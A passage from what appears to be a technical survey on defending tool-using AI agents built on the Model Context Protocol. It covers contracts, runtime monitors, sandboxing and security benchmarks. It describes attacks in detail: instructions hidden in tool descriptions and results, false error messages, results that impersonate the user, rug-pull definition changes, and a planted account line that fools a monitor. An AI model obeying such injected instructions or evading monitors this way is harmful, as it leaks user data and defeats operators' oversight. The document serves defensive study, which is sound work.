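The schema check on the converter's reply is only as strict as the schema its provider wrote. A Model Context Protocol proposal allows output schemas to describe any JSON value, including a plain string. If the converter declares its output as a string, an injected instruction passes the check. The firm should therefore require separate fields and give the model only those fields.

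Format checks also can't tell whether the result is suitable for the task. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, add a condition that must hold before a tool runs and another that its result must satisfy. They use the notation of Hoare logic, a method for reasoning about whether programs are correct:

$$\{P_t\}\ t\ \{Q_t\}$$

Here $t$ is the tool, $P_t$ its precondition and $Q_t$ its postcondition. For the converter, $P_t$ might require a known amount and two valid currency codes. $Q_t$ might require a positive result in the requested currency and a rate dated today.

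ToolGate keeps a state, which is a record of the request and the facts it has verified so far. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The model reads the request and a summary of the state, then either answers or asks for a tool.
2. If it asks for a tool, a search component produces a ranked shortlist.
3. ToolGate goes through the shortlist in order and skips any tool whose precondition does not hold.
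4. For the next eligible tool, it generates arguments and runs the tool.
5. If the result satisfies the postcondition, ToolGate adds it to the state and returns to the model.
6. If the result fails, ToolGate discards it, marks the tool as failed and tries the next one. It stops with a failure if no tool succeeds.

If $S_k$ is the state before the call and $r_t$ the result, the update is

$$S_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \text{Update}_t(S_k, r_t) & \text{if } r_t \text{ is well formed and } (S_k,r_t) \models Q_t \\ S_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

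The symbol $\models$ means that the state and result satisfy the condition. A rejected result therefore leaves the recorded facts unchanged.

On MCP-Universe, a benchmark with real MCP servers, ToolGate rejected about 29.4% of attempted calls. Precondition checks rejected 17.6% of all attempted calls, mostly for invented values and badly formed arguments. Postcondition checks rejected the other 11.8%, including 6.3% for empty results that a tool had reported as successes. GPT-5.2's average task success was 57.0% with both checks, 52.5% without preconditions, 46.2% without postconditions and 37.6% without either.

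These tests measured reliability and included no attackers. A converter that secretly copied each amount elsewhere would satisfy its postcondition if it returned the right number of euros. The contracts can also be too strict. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the weather in New York and a tool correctly returns the temperature and conditions. ToolGate rejects the answer because it omits the humidity, which the user never asked for, and calls another tool.

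That fallback could be harmful with tools that change something, because ToolGate checks the postcondition only after the tool has run. If a payment tool sends the money but returns an incomplete receipt, ToolGate will discard the receipt and may pay again through the next tool on the list. An operator would need to exclude such tools from automatic retries or first check whether the payment went through.

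### Rules over sequences of calls

A sequence of tool calls can be harmful even when each call looks acceptable on its own. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two bank transfers. In both, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The recipient's account number appears in the transaction history in the legitimate case, but only in the text of an email in the attack. A monitor can't distinguish the two from the final call alone, so it has to record where the account number came from.

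*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks an agent's tool calls against contracts containing rules about the calls' order, number and arguments. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent's conduct. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. ContrAgent blocks a call that permanently breaks either part and reports which part failed, so the operator knows whether to investigate the agent or the service.

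One of its rules, in words, is that the agent may issue a refund only after checking the policy. In temporal logic, which describes how events relate over time, the rule is

$$(\neg\,\text{refund}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{check})\ \lor\ \mathsf{G}\,\neg\,\text{refund}$$

$\mathsf{U}$ means "until" and $\mathsf{G}$ means "always". The rule holds if no refund occurs until a check does, or if no refund occurs at all. ContrAgent can combine such a rule with a limit on the amount. With a $42 limit, it blocks a $50 refund even after approval.

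Some rules require a later action, such as a confirmation after every refund. No single call can break such a rule, because the agent might still send the confirmation. ContrAgent therefore leaves the obligation open until the session ends.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent by replaying recorded AgentDojo runs and checking each proposed call. It blocked actions whose target came from a tool's output and lay outside the task's legitimate targets. For GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. However, ContrAgent took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference data, so it had unusually good information about what each user wanted. A version that learned its rules from the recorded attacks had an attack success rate of 0.79%, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on the same attacks,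 so that figure is weak evidence of how it would perform against new ones.

Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some made the agent give a harmful answer in its own text, and others only distracted it from the task. The rest used arguments that were legitimate in themselves.

A separate live test measured how well agents followed written customer-service procedures. Without the procedure, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91% of permitted tasks but refused only 32% of forbidden ones. Including the procedure in the prompt raised correct refusals to 94% but cut completions to 64%, because the model also refused permitted tasks. With ContrAgent, the figures were 98% and 90%. This is good evidence for enforcing clear procedures in code, though the test included no malicious tools.

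### False alarms and harms that depend on meaning

Kekatos and colleagues tested more general rules, such as requiring approval before an agent deletes something, sends data out or makes a payment. They replayed recorded runs instead of running an agent live. Their monitor detected 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o and 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a collection of harmful sequences built from calls that look harmless individually. But it also raised an alarm in 36 of 123 ordinary AgentDojo runs (29.3%).

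The monitor raised false alarms because AgentDojo gives the agent one message from the user and then lets it work alone. The user never has a chance to approve a proposed action, so the monitor flagged every action of a risky type. In the banking tasks, it detected 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of ordinary runs, because much of a banking agent's work is making payments.

A more specific rule allows a transfer only to an account that has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. For any payee $p$, it is

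$$\square\,\forall p.\ \big(\text{transfer}(p) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{known}(p)\big)$$

In this rule, the square means "always" and the filled diamond means "at some earlier point". Compared with flagging all unapproved financial actions, the rule reduced false alarms in the banking tasks from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 ordinary runs. Across 700 ordinary runs by many models, the rule removed 75 false alarms.

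An attacker can also mislead the monitor. When the researchers added one line that looked like account data and named the attacker's account, that account counted as known in 94.0% of the banking runs that the rule had flagged. They fixed this by accepting only accounts returned by a lookup that the agent had actually made, which reduced the evasion rate to zero without changing detection or false alarms. The fix doesn't work if the attacker controls the lookup tool, which is a serious limitation when tools may be malicious.

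Some harms depend on what the content means and leave no suspicious sequence of tool calls. For example, an agent might use the right email tool to send false tax advice to the right client. About 29% of STAC cases were of content-dependent kinds, such as harmful text or misplaced trust in a tool's result. The general rules could flag these cases only by detecting that the agent sent something. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that includes many such harms, the rules detected 23.6% of unsafe records and wrongly flagged 16.3% of safe ones.

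ContrAgent detected 87.0% of the unsafe R-Judge records, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct. Xiao and colleagues wrote its rules from the benchmark's own list of risks, which probably explains much of the gap. Carefully written rules can cover more than general ones, but a firm has to anticipate its own risks to write them.

### Limiting the damage when detection fails

Least privilege means giving a tool only the access it needs. By default, MCP servers instead run with full trust and broad access to the host system (*AgentBound*, 2025). Under AgentBound, each server declares the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network, and separate software blocks everything else.

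*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every server in a container or virtual machine. The operator makes the file system read-only except for chosen folders, restricts network access to approved addresses and limits processor, memory and disk use. The container must not inherit the host's passwords or settings.

A local converter needs one network address and no access to the firm's files. If an update added code to copy receipts to a second address, the sandbox would block both the file access and the connection, even if nobody had noticed the update. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports growing interest in this kind of containment, because an agent's mistakes can now have real effects before anyone detects them.

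*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) recommends short-lived credentials and a fresh permission check on every call. Many servers fall short of this. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes MCP servers that perform no authorisation checks and others that authorise once and save the result without tying it to the caller. On the second kind of server, another caller could use the permission granted to the first.

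The firm can't sandbox a remote provider's machine, but it can send the provider less data. For example, it could ask the converter for the value of one dollar and do the multiplication itself. The provider would still learn which currencies the firm uses, but not the amount on the receipt.

For tools that need confidential data, Aun and colleagues propose germline execution, which starts each call in a fresh copy of the tool made from a process that has never held user data. If a call involves information for destinations with different permissions, each destination gets its own copy of the tool, containing only the data that destination may see. Hidden code in a copy still runs, but it has no other data to disclose. The researchers detected unauthorised disclosure in none of 153 attack runs, compared with 5.9% to 74.5% of runs under other defences and a reduced version of germline execution.

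This protection requires the operator to run the tool and label the data correctly. It treats ordinary arguments as public, so confidential content must be sent separately as a labelled item. It also doesn't prevent harmful commands to a permitted destination, such as one to delete the firm's records there.

### What the controls cost

The reported delays come from different machines and tasks, so only large differences between them mean much:

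| Control | Reported time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kale's proxy | Less than 10 ms added per call | Kale's figure, with no measurement reported |
| ToolContractGate | 0.18 ms per decision | One run, with times cut to whole milliseconds |
| HCP | 0.26 and 0.31 ms added | Two series of file copies through MCP |
| ContrAgent | 0.16 ms added per call | AgentDojo calls on a laptop |
| Model-based filters | About 50 to 500 ms added per call | Approximate figures from Xiao and colleagues |
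| Germline execution | 10 to 49 ms for the whole call | Calls that needed only one copy of the tool |

Kale's figure is plausible for comparing schemas and hashes, given how little time the measured rule checks took. It may be too low if the proxy also has to fetch a fresh tool list. ToolGate's paper doesn't report the delay per check. However, with GPT-5.2, the system reduced the average number of tool-calling steps on ToolBench from 6.78 to 4.21, which could save more time than the checks take.

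The work these controls require of people is likely to be a bigger burden than any of these delays. ToolContractGate uses contracts written by hand, and ContrAgent uses rules that people reviewed after a language model drafted them. False alarms then add more work for as long as a rule is in use. At the 29.3% rate that Kekatos and colleagues measured, an agent handling 100 ordinary tasks a day would send about 29 of them to someone for review.

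## Testing and monitoring the two stages

The accounting firm must test these controls to find out whether they work. Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of valid trials in which an attack reached its goal, but they define the goal differently. According to Baek and colleagues, a successful attack may mean that the agent wrote prohibited text, chose a malicious tool, disclosed information or changed an outside system. Two attacks with the same success rate may therefore do very different amounts of damage, and the firm may need to stop them at different stages.

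### What a test can count

Suppose a tester adds a malicious currency converter to a large registry. The attack may involve a sequence of six events, and the tester can count any of them.

| Event | Stage | Measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool enters the shortlist | Selection | Share of requests for which the retriever returns it | Whether the model prefers it to the others |
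| The model chooses it | Selection | Misbinding rate, or the provider's share of choices | Whether the user or a proxy stops the call |
| The client sends the call | Start of execution | Share of trials with a call, including its arguments | Whether the tool acted on it |
| The code runs | Execution | Entries in the tool's own log | Whether the run was harmful |
| The code contacts the attacker | Execution | Requests that reach a server the tester controls | Whether they contained anything confidential |
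| The harm occurs | Execution | A deleted file, a payment or a leaked secret | Whether the user could have noticed |

If each event depends on the one before, the chance of harm is a product. In a shortened form:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{shortlisted}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{shortlisted}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{chosen})$$

If the retriever shortlists the converter for 40% of requests, the model chooses it in half of those cases, and 90% of its runs do harm, the attack does harm in 18% of requests. Another attack could reach 18% with a tool that the model always chooses but whose instructions it seldom obeys. The firm would need a better selection rule against the first attack and better execution controls against the second.

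The product doesn't apply to poisoned definitions that redirect other tools, because the poisoned tool doesn't have to run. The tester has to look instead for changes in calls to legitimate tools.

*SEAL* (2026), which presents a tool poisoning attack, argues that the harm is largely done once an agent chooses a malicious tool, since the tool's code runs automatically. This is a fair assumption for a tool that deletes a local file, because the code only has to run. It held less well for a tool that returned a false security alert to make the agent abandon its task, which also depends on the model treating the alert as real. The rate of completed harm for that tool was as low as 66.67%.

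Testers should also report how often the agent finished the user's task. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) does this for attacks on tools that web pages offer to agents. One attack exploited the timing of tool registration and made agents call the malicious tool in every trial, but the agents completed only 17% of tasks. Another manipulated the tool's description and succeeded in 59% of trials, and the agents completed 81% of tasks. The second may be more dangerous, because users whose tasks are completed have little reason to investigate. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) also reports task completion, and it counts an attack as successful only if its side effect appears in the sandbox.

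Testers should also run a defence on ordinary tasks, because one that blocks every call would reduce the attack success rate to zero. They should run the same tasks without the defence, so that they don't count the agent's own mistakes as false alarms.

### Two oracles and three tiers of evidence

Shaikh and Montaruli counted a trial as a successful attack if either of two oracles, or detection procedures, found evidence of one. The intent oracle searched the calls the agent sent for the address of a server the researchers controlled, a marker from the planted secret, or an attempt to read the secret file. The execution oracle checked that server's log for requests that arrived during the trial.

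The researchers then sorted the successes by the strength of the evidence:

| Strongest evidence | Trials | Share of 9,215 valid trials (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent a call that served the attack | 1,371 | 14.9 |
| The researchers' server received a request without the secret | 487 | 5.3 |
| The researchers' server received the secret | 255 | 2.8 |
| Any of these | 2,113 | 22.9 |

The attack success rate is 22.9% if any evidence counts as success, 8.1% if success requires confirmed network contact (742 trials), and 2.8% if it requires a confirmed leak.

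The 2.8% figure may miss attacks that would succeed in practice, so it does not show that the other two figures are exaggerated. In 1,067 of the 1,371 trials without network contact, the agent had called a tool on the malicious server itself, such as `send_data`. These tools were stubs that recorded the call and returned a dummy reply without contacting anything, so the calls could not produce evidence of network contact, whatever the agent put in them. A real attacker would supply a working tool, and its code would receive any secret in the arguments as soon as the agent made the call.

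In another 290 of these trials, the agent read the planted file, which needs no network access. This is unauthorised access but not yet a leak. In the remaining 14, the agent called tools that the scenario had forbidden. The 2.8% is best treated as a minimum for leaks, while 22.9% better reflects how often the agents acted on the attacker's content.

Neither oracle was sufficient alone. Thirteen successes appeared only in the researchers' server log. Several frameworks also replace tool names with hashes in their transcripts, so the researchers needed the malicious server's log to avoid missing some calls. Both oracles detect signs of a leak, so they would miss an attack that corrupted a spreadsheet.

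Repeating the whole experiment barely changed the overall rate, but 635 of the 9,720 trials (6.5%) ended in a different verdict. A single trial is therefore weak evidence about any one combination of model, framework and attack.

### MCP Security Bench

Zhang and colleagues built MCP Security Bench by combining 65 user tasks with 405 malicious tools to make 2,000 attack instances. These cover 12 attack types across the benchmark's three stages. The tools actually run, and the benchmark's software then checks the agent's workspace for effects such as changes to sensitive data. It counts a user's task as complete if the agent called the legitimate tools the task required.

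Five of the 12 types use a single attack:

| Stage | Attack | Average success over ten models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Instructions in a tool's description | 20.21 |
| Invocation | A parameter that the tool doesn't need | 76.50 |
| Response | A result that impersonates the user | 45.69 |
| Response | A false error message | 39.21 |
| Response | Instructions in data that a legitimate tool retrieves | 20.00 |

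The other seven types combine attacks, and the average over all 12 is 40.35%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are least secure at the invocation stage. The evidence for this ranking is thin, because they test only one attack at that stage. In their example, the attack uses an extra parameter to obtain the name of the language model. Revealing that name does much less harm than stopping a running program, which the example instructions for the other stages tell the agent to do.

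The tests also differed in whether the agent could choose a legitimate tool. It couldn't in the tests of extra parameters, impersonation and false errors, so those rates mostly show what happens after the agent calls the malicious tool. When the researchers added legitimate tools and described the malicious one as the best in the world, average attack success fell from 76.50% to 42.50% for extra parameters, from 45.69% to 32.44% for impersonation and from 39.21% to 30.38% for false errors.

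GPT-5's results show that a combined rate can be misleading. The self-promoting tool succeeded in 86.25% of trials when it requested an extra parameter, but in only 1.25% when it returned a false error. GPT-5 apparently chose the promoted tool readily but then ignored its error messages, so the 1.25% alone could give the false impression that the promotion had failed.

A test needs to record whether the model selects the tool, because dividing one of these rates by another doesn't reliably give the chance of selection. GPT-4o-mini filled in the extra parameter in 95% of trials without competition but in 5% of trials with it, although the same kind of promotion led to success in 50% of trials with false errors. The extra parameter is part of the schema that the model reads before choosing a tool, so it may have made GPT-4o-mini less likely to choose that one.

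Zhang and colleagues combine security and usefulness in a measure called net resilient performance:

$$\text{NRP} = \text{PUA} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

GPT-5 had the highest score, 52.99%. It completed 84.33% of user tasks while under attack (performance under attack, or PUA), and 37.17% of attacks succeeded (attack success rate, or ASR).

Very different agents can get similar scores. Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.37% and Qwen3 8B scored 26.99%, but attacks succeeded against Llama in 19.74% of cases and against Qwen in 47.23%. Qwen's score was close to Llama's because it completed more tasks, but that would do little to reassure a firm whose agent makes payments. The product also doesn't measure how often an agent resisted the attack and finished the task in the same trial.

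Reporting attack success and task completion separately is more useful than combining them into one score. A detector called MCIP cut the average attack success rate by 11.66 percentage points, but it also cut task completion by 7.59 points. The combined score rose by only 1.18 points on average, and for GPT-5 it fell from 52.99% to 46.73%.

All ten models date from 2024 or 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, but the newest Claude models did very well in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, so the pattern may no longer hold.

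### Faults in the test itself

A test can run without an error message and still measure the wrong thing. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data that agents read. The benchmark's software inserted the malicious text only when a description of the data source matched one of four exact phrases. As a result, 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent, but those 39 still counted as trials.

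The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, whatever the arguments. An agent that ignored the attack and queried a database for the user could therefore count as compromised. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs by their tool arguments, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

For Llama 3.1 8B, an earlier attack success rate of 62.8% fell to zero under the corrected test, even though the model had opened the malicious content in 41 of 43 attacks. This doesn't prove that the model is safe, because Shaw did not adapt the attacks to it. Another model could not produce valid tool calls, so Shaw classifies its security as unmeasurable. The benchmark's 43 attacks were also too few to reliably detect a fall in attack success from 60% to 35%, which would take 62 attacks per condition.

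The simulated tools can be faulty too. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) audited 34 tools from four agent benchmarks. Each tool was documented as changing something. For most, they wrote a contract from the tool's documentation, called the tool in a fresh environment and compared the environment before and after. They confirmed faults in seven tools and a separate fault in one benchmark's grading.

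The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's patient records. When an agent submits a new entry, the environment reports success but never saves the entry. The MedAgentBench paper discloses this simplification, but the agent isn't told, and the grading software accepts the success message as evidence. The published success rates for these tasks, which reach 71.33%, therefore show only whether agents sent the right request.

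Another benchmark, tau2-bench, has a tool for adding mobile data to a customer's phone line. The tool's documentation requires the line to be active, but someone had disabled the check for this in the code. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 sequences in which an agent suspends a line, adds data to it and reactivates it. The benchmark's grader passed all 1,120, then failed all of them once the researchers had repaired the tool. This proves that the grader can pass sequences that rely on a faulty tool. It doesn't show that agents often trigger the fault, and none of the benchmark's own reference solutions do.

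AgentDojo, which several tests of execution controls used, has similar problems. At least five of its 25 state-changing tools do not match their documentation. For example, its calendar tool marks an event as cancelled but leaves it in listings that should exclude it. The audit doesn't establish that any published AgentDojo score is wrong, since a fault changes a score only if an agent triggers it and the grader reads the affected data.

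Testers can catch many of these faults before a run. Shaw's replacement software stops if the malicious text has no valid location, if the user's task would never lead the agent to read it, or if no available tool could carry out the attacker's goal.

### Monitoring what the agent chooses

In daily use, the firm doesn't know in advance which tool calls are attacks, so it has to look for anything that differs from what it approved or from what is normal.

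For each kind of task, the firm can count how often the agent chooses each provider. If it has approved only one converter, a single call to another provider should raise an alarm. If it allows five equivalent converters and the agent chooses evenly among them, each should receive about 20 of every 100 conversions, with a standard deviation of four. A rise from 20 to 60 just after a provider rewrites its description would be far too large to be chance, but it would not prove manipulation, because the provider may have written better documentation. Models can also favour tools because of their position in the list, so the agent's past choices are a better baseline than an even split.

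Selection shares won't reveal an attacker's tool that has been chosen every time from the start, because its share never changes. Some models in Anbiaee and colleagues' experiment had perfect binding stability because they always chose the attacker's tool. The firm should therefore compare each choice with the provider it intended. It should also count the agent's clarifying questions, since a rise may mean that a look-alike tool has appeared.

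Changes to tool definitions are easy to detect with hashes, but most are benign. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and recent versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Protocol upgrades add more changes. As *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) notes, MCP's versioning rules set no date for retiring older versions, so servers may keep switching to newer ones for years.

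Bharti found that checking only the servers that have changed most often, to save effort, misses too many changes on other servers. Bharti recommends tying each approval to the exact content approved and periodically checking every server.

The interval between checks also matters. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested public servers for rug pulls by fetching each tool list twice, 30 seconds apart or with a tool call in between. This test would catch a definition that changes almost immediately, but not one that changes after three weeks.

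### Monitoring what the tool does

For a local tool, the firm can log every network destination and check whether the changes in files and records after a call match the side effects that the provider declared. Where possible, it should get this evidence from somewhere other than the tool. A bank statement is better evidence of a payment than the payment tool's success message, as the fault in MedAgentBench suggests.

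Unusual results are harder to define. Chen and colleagues ran 18 real servers and found that, after they removed details that ought to vary, ten gave the same replies on all three passes and four gave varying replies. One documentation search's replies differed from each other by 0.83 to 1.00, where 1.00 is the maximum, so comparing them with an old baseline would be almost useless. The firm could instead check the converter's rate against a second source and raise an alarm if the two differ by more than a set amount.

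Shaikh and Montaruli recommend planting fake credentials and monitoring whether tools send them anywhere, in live systems as well as in tests. No honest tool has a reason to send one, so this should produce far fewer false alarms than their text scanner. In a large registry, most of the scanner's alarms would be wrong.

Signals from the two stages are more informative together. *ChainWatch* (2026) proposes rules that follow a whole session. In the WhatsApp attack that the NSA describes, these rules would flag the changed hash of a tool definition and then the redirection of messages. The paper traces published attacks through the rules, which is a reasonable check of the design but does not measure how often the rules raise false alarms in ordinary sessions.

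### Linking a choice to its run

If the converter's definition causes the agent to send an invoice to the wrong address, the email tool's log contains only a valid call with that address. An investigator can find the cause only if the firm saved a record of every tool definition in the model's context, including those of tools the agent didn't choose.

Each call should therefore have an identifier that connects it to:

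- the user's request and the shortlist, with the verified provider and definition hash of every tool on it;
- the chosen tool, its arguments, and the permission or approval that allowed the call;
- the hash of the local code, or the address and reported version of the remote server;
- the connections and side effects that the firm could observe;
- the result, and any later calls that used it.

The record should include blocked calls. Shaw points out that without them, the firm can't distinguish an attack that a control stopped from one that the agent never attempted. Baek and colleagues recommend also recording the model's version and settings, its permissions and the contents of its memory, because the same model and prompt can lead to different actions when the memory or a tool's reply changes. Such logs hold much of the data an attacker would want, so the firm has to restrict access to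 them and delete them when it no longer needs them.

### When to suspend a tool

A sensible rule is to suspend a tool immediately when there is direct evidence that a limit was broken, and to review weaker signals. Switching off a tool at every signal would soon make the agent useless.

| Response | Signals |
|---|---|
| Suspend the tool at once | It contacts an unapproved address, sends the planted credential, or writes data although it is approved as read-only. Its definition or code changes under the same version number. |
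| Keep the approved version until someone approves the new one | The provider releases a new version, changes the schema, requests another permission or updates a dependency. |
| Investigate while the tool keeps running | Its selection share jumps, users get more clarifying questions, or its results fall outside their normal range. |

The firm can't keep the old version of a provider-hosted tool, so it has to suspend the tool when a change needs approval. It should also suspend a tool whose owner changes without explanation, since someone may have claimed an abandoned account.

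Suspension doesn't undo what the tool has already done. Baek and colleagues say recovery may require revoking credentials, interrupting delegated tasks and rolling back the agent's memory. The firm should also use its call records to find every result the tool has returned since it last passed a check. An attacker may try to trigger a suspension to interrupt the firm's work, so it helps to have a second approved converter ready.

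### Servers that do not last

A firm can build a baseline only if the server stays online long enough for the firm to learn how it behaves. Padilla repeatedly scanned the public internet for MCP servers in July 2026. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. Padilla attributes this mostly to temporary deployments, such as previews of unfinished software, automated tests and developers' laptops that go offline.

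Two scans are not enough to distinguish a deleted server from one that was briefly offline. The study also covers only publicly reachable servers, and a single researcher carried it out. The figure may be much too high for an established commercial service. *MCPEvol-Bench* found a slower decline in a different set of remote servers, where the share of working servers fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over twelve weeks.

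A monitor can't collect a month of normal behaviour from a server that lasts three days. If the server returns at a new address, a monitor that identifies servers by address will lose its history, and an attacker can discard a bad record by changing address. Padilla warns that a vulnerable server may reappear elsewhere with the same flaw, so a server's disappearance isn't evidence that it was repaired.

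The firm can tie its baseline to the verified publisher and, for a local tool, to the hash of the code. For a provider-hosted tool, it can rely only on the publisher's identity and the tool's replies. Whenever the server returns, the firm can repeat its test calls within minutes, but it needs longer to establish normal selection shares. Until then, it could ask the converter only for exchange rates.
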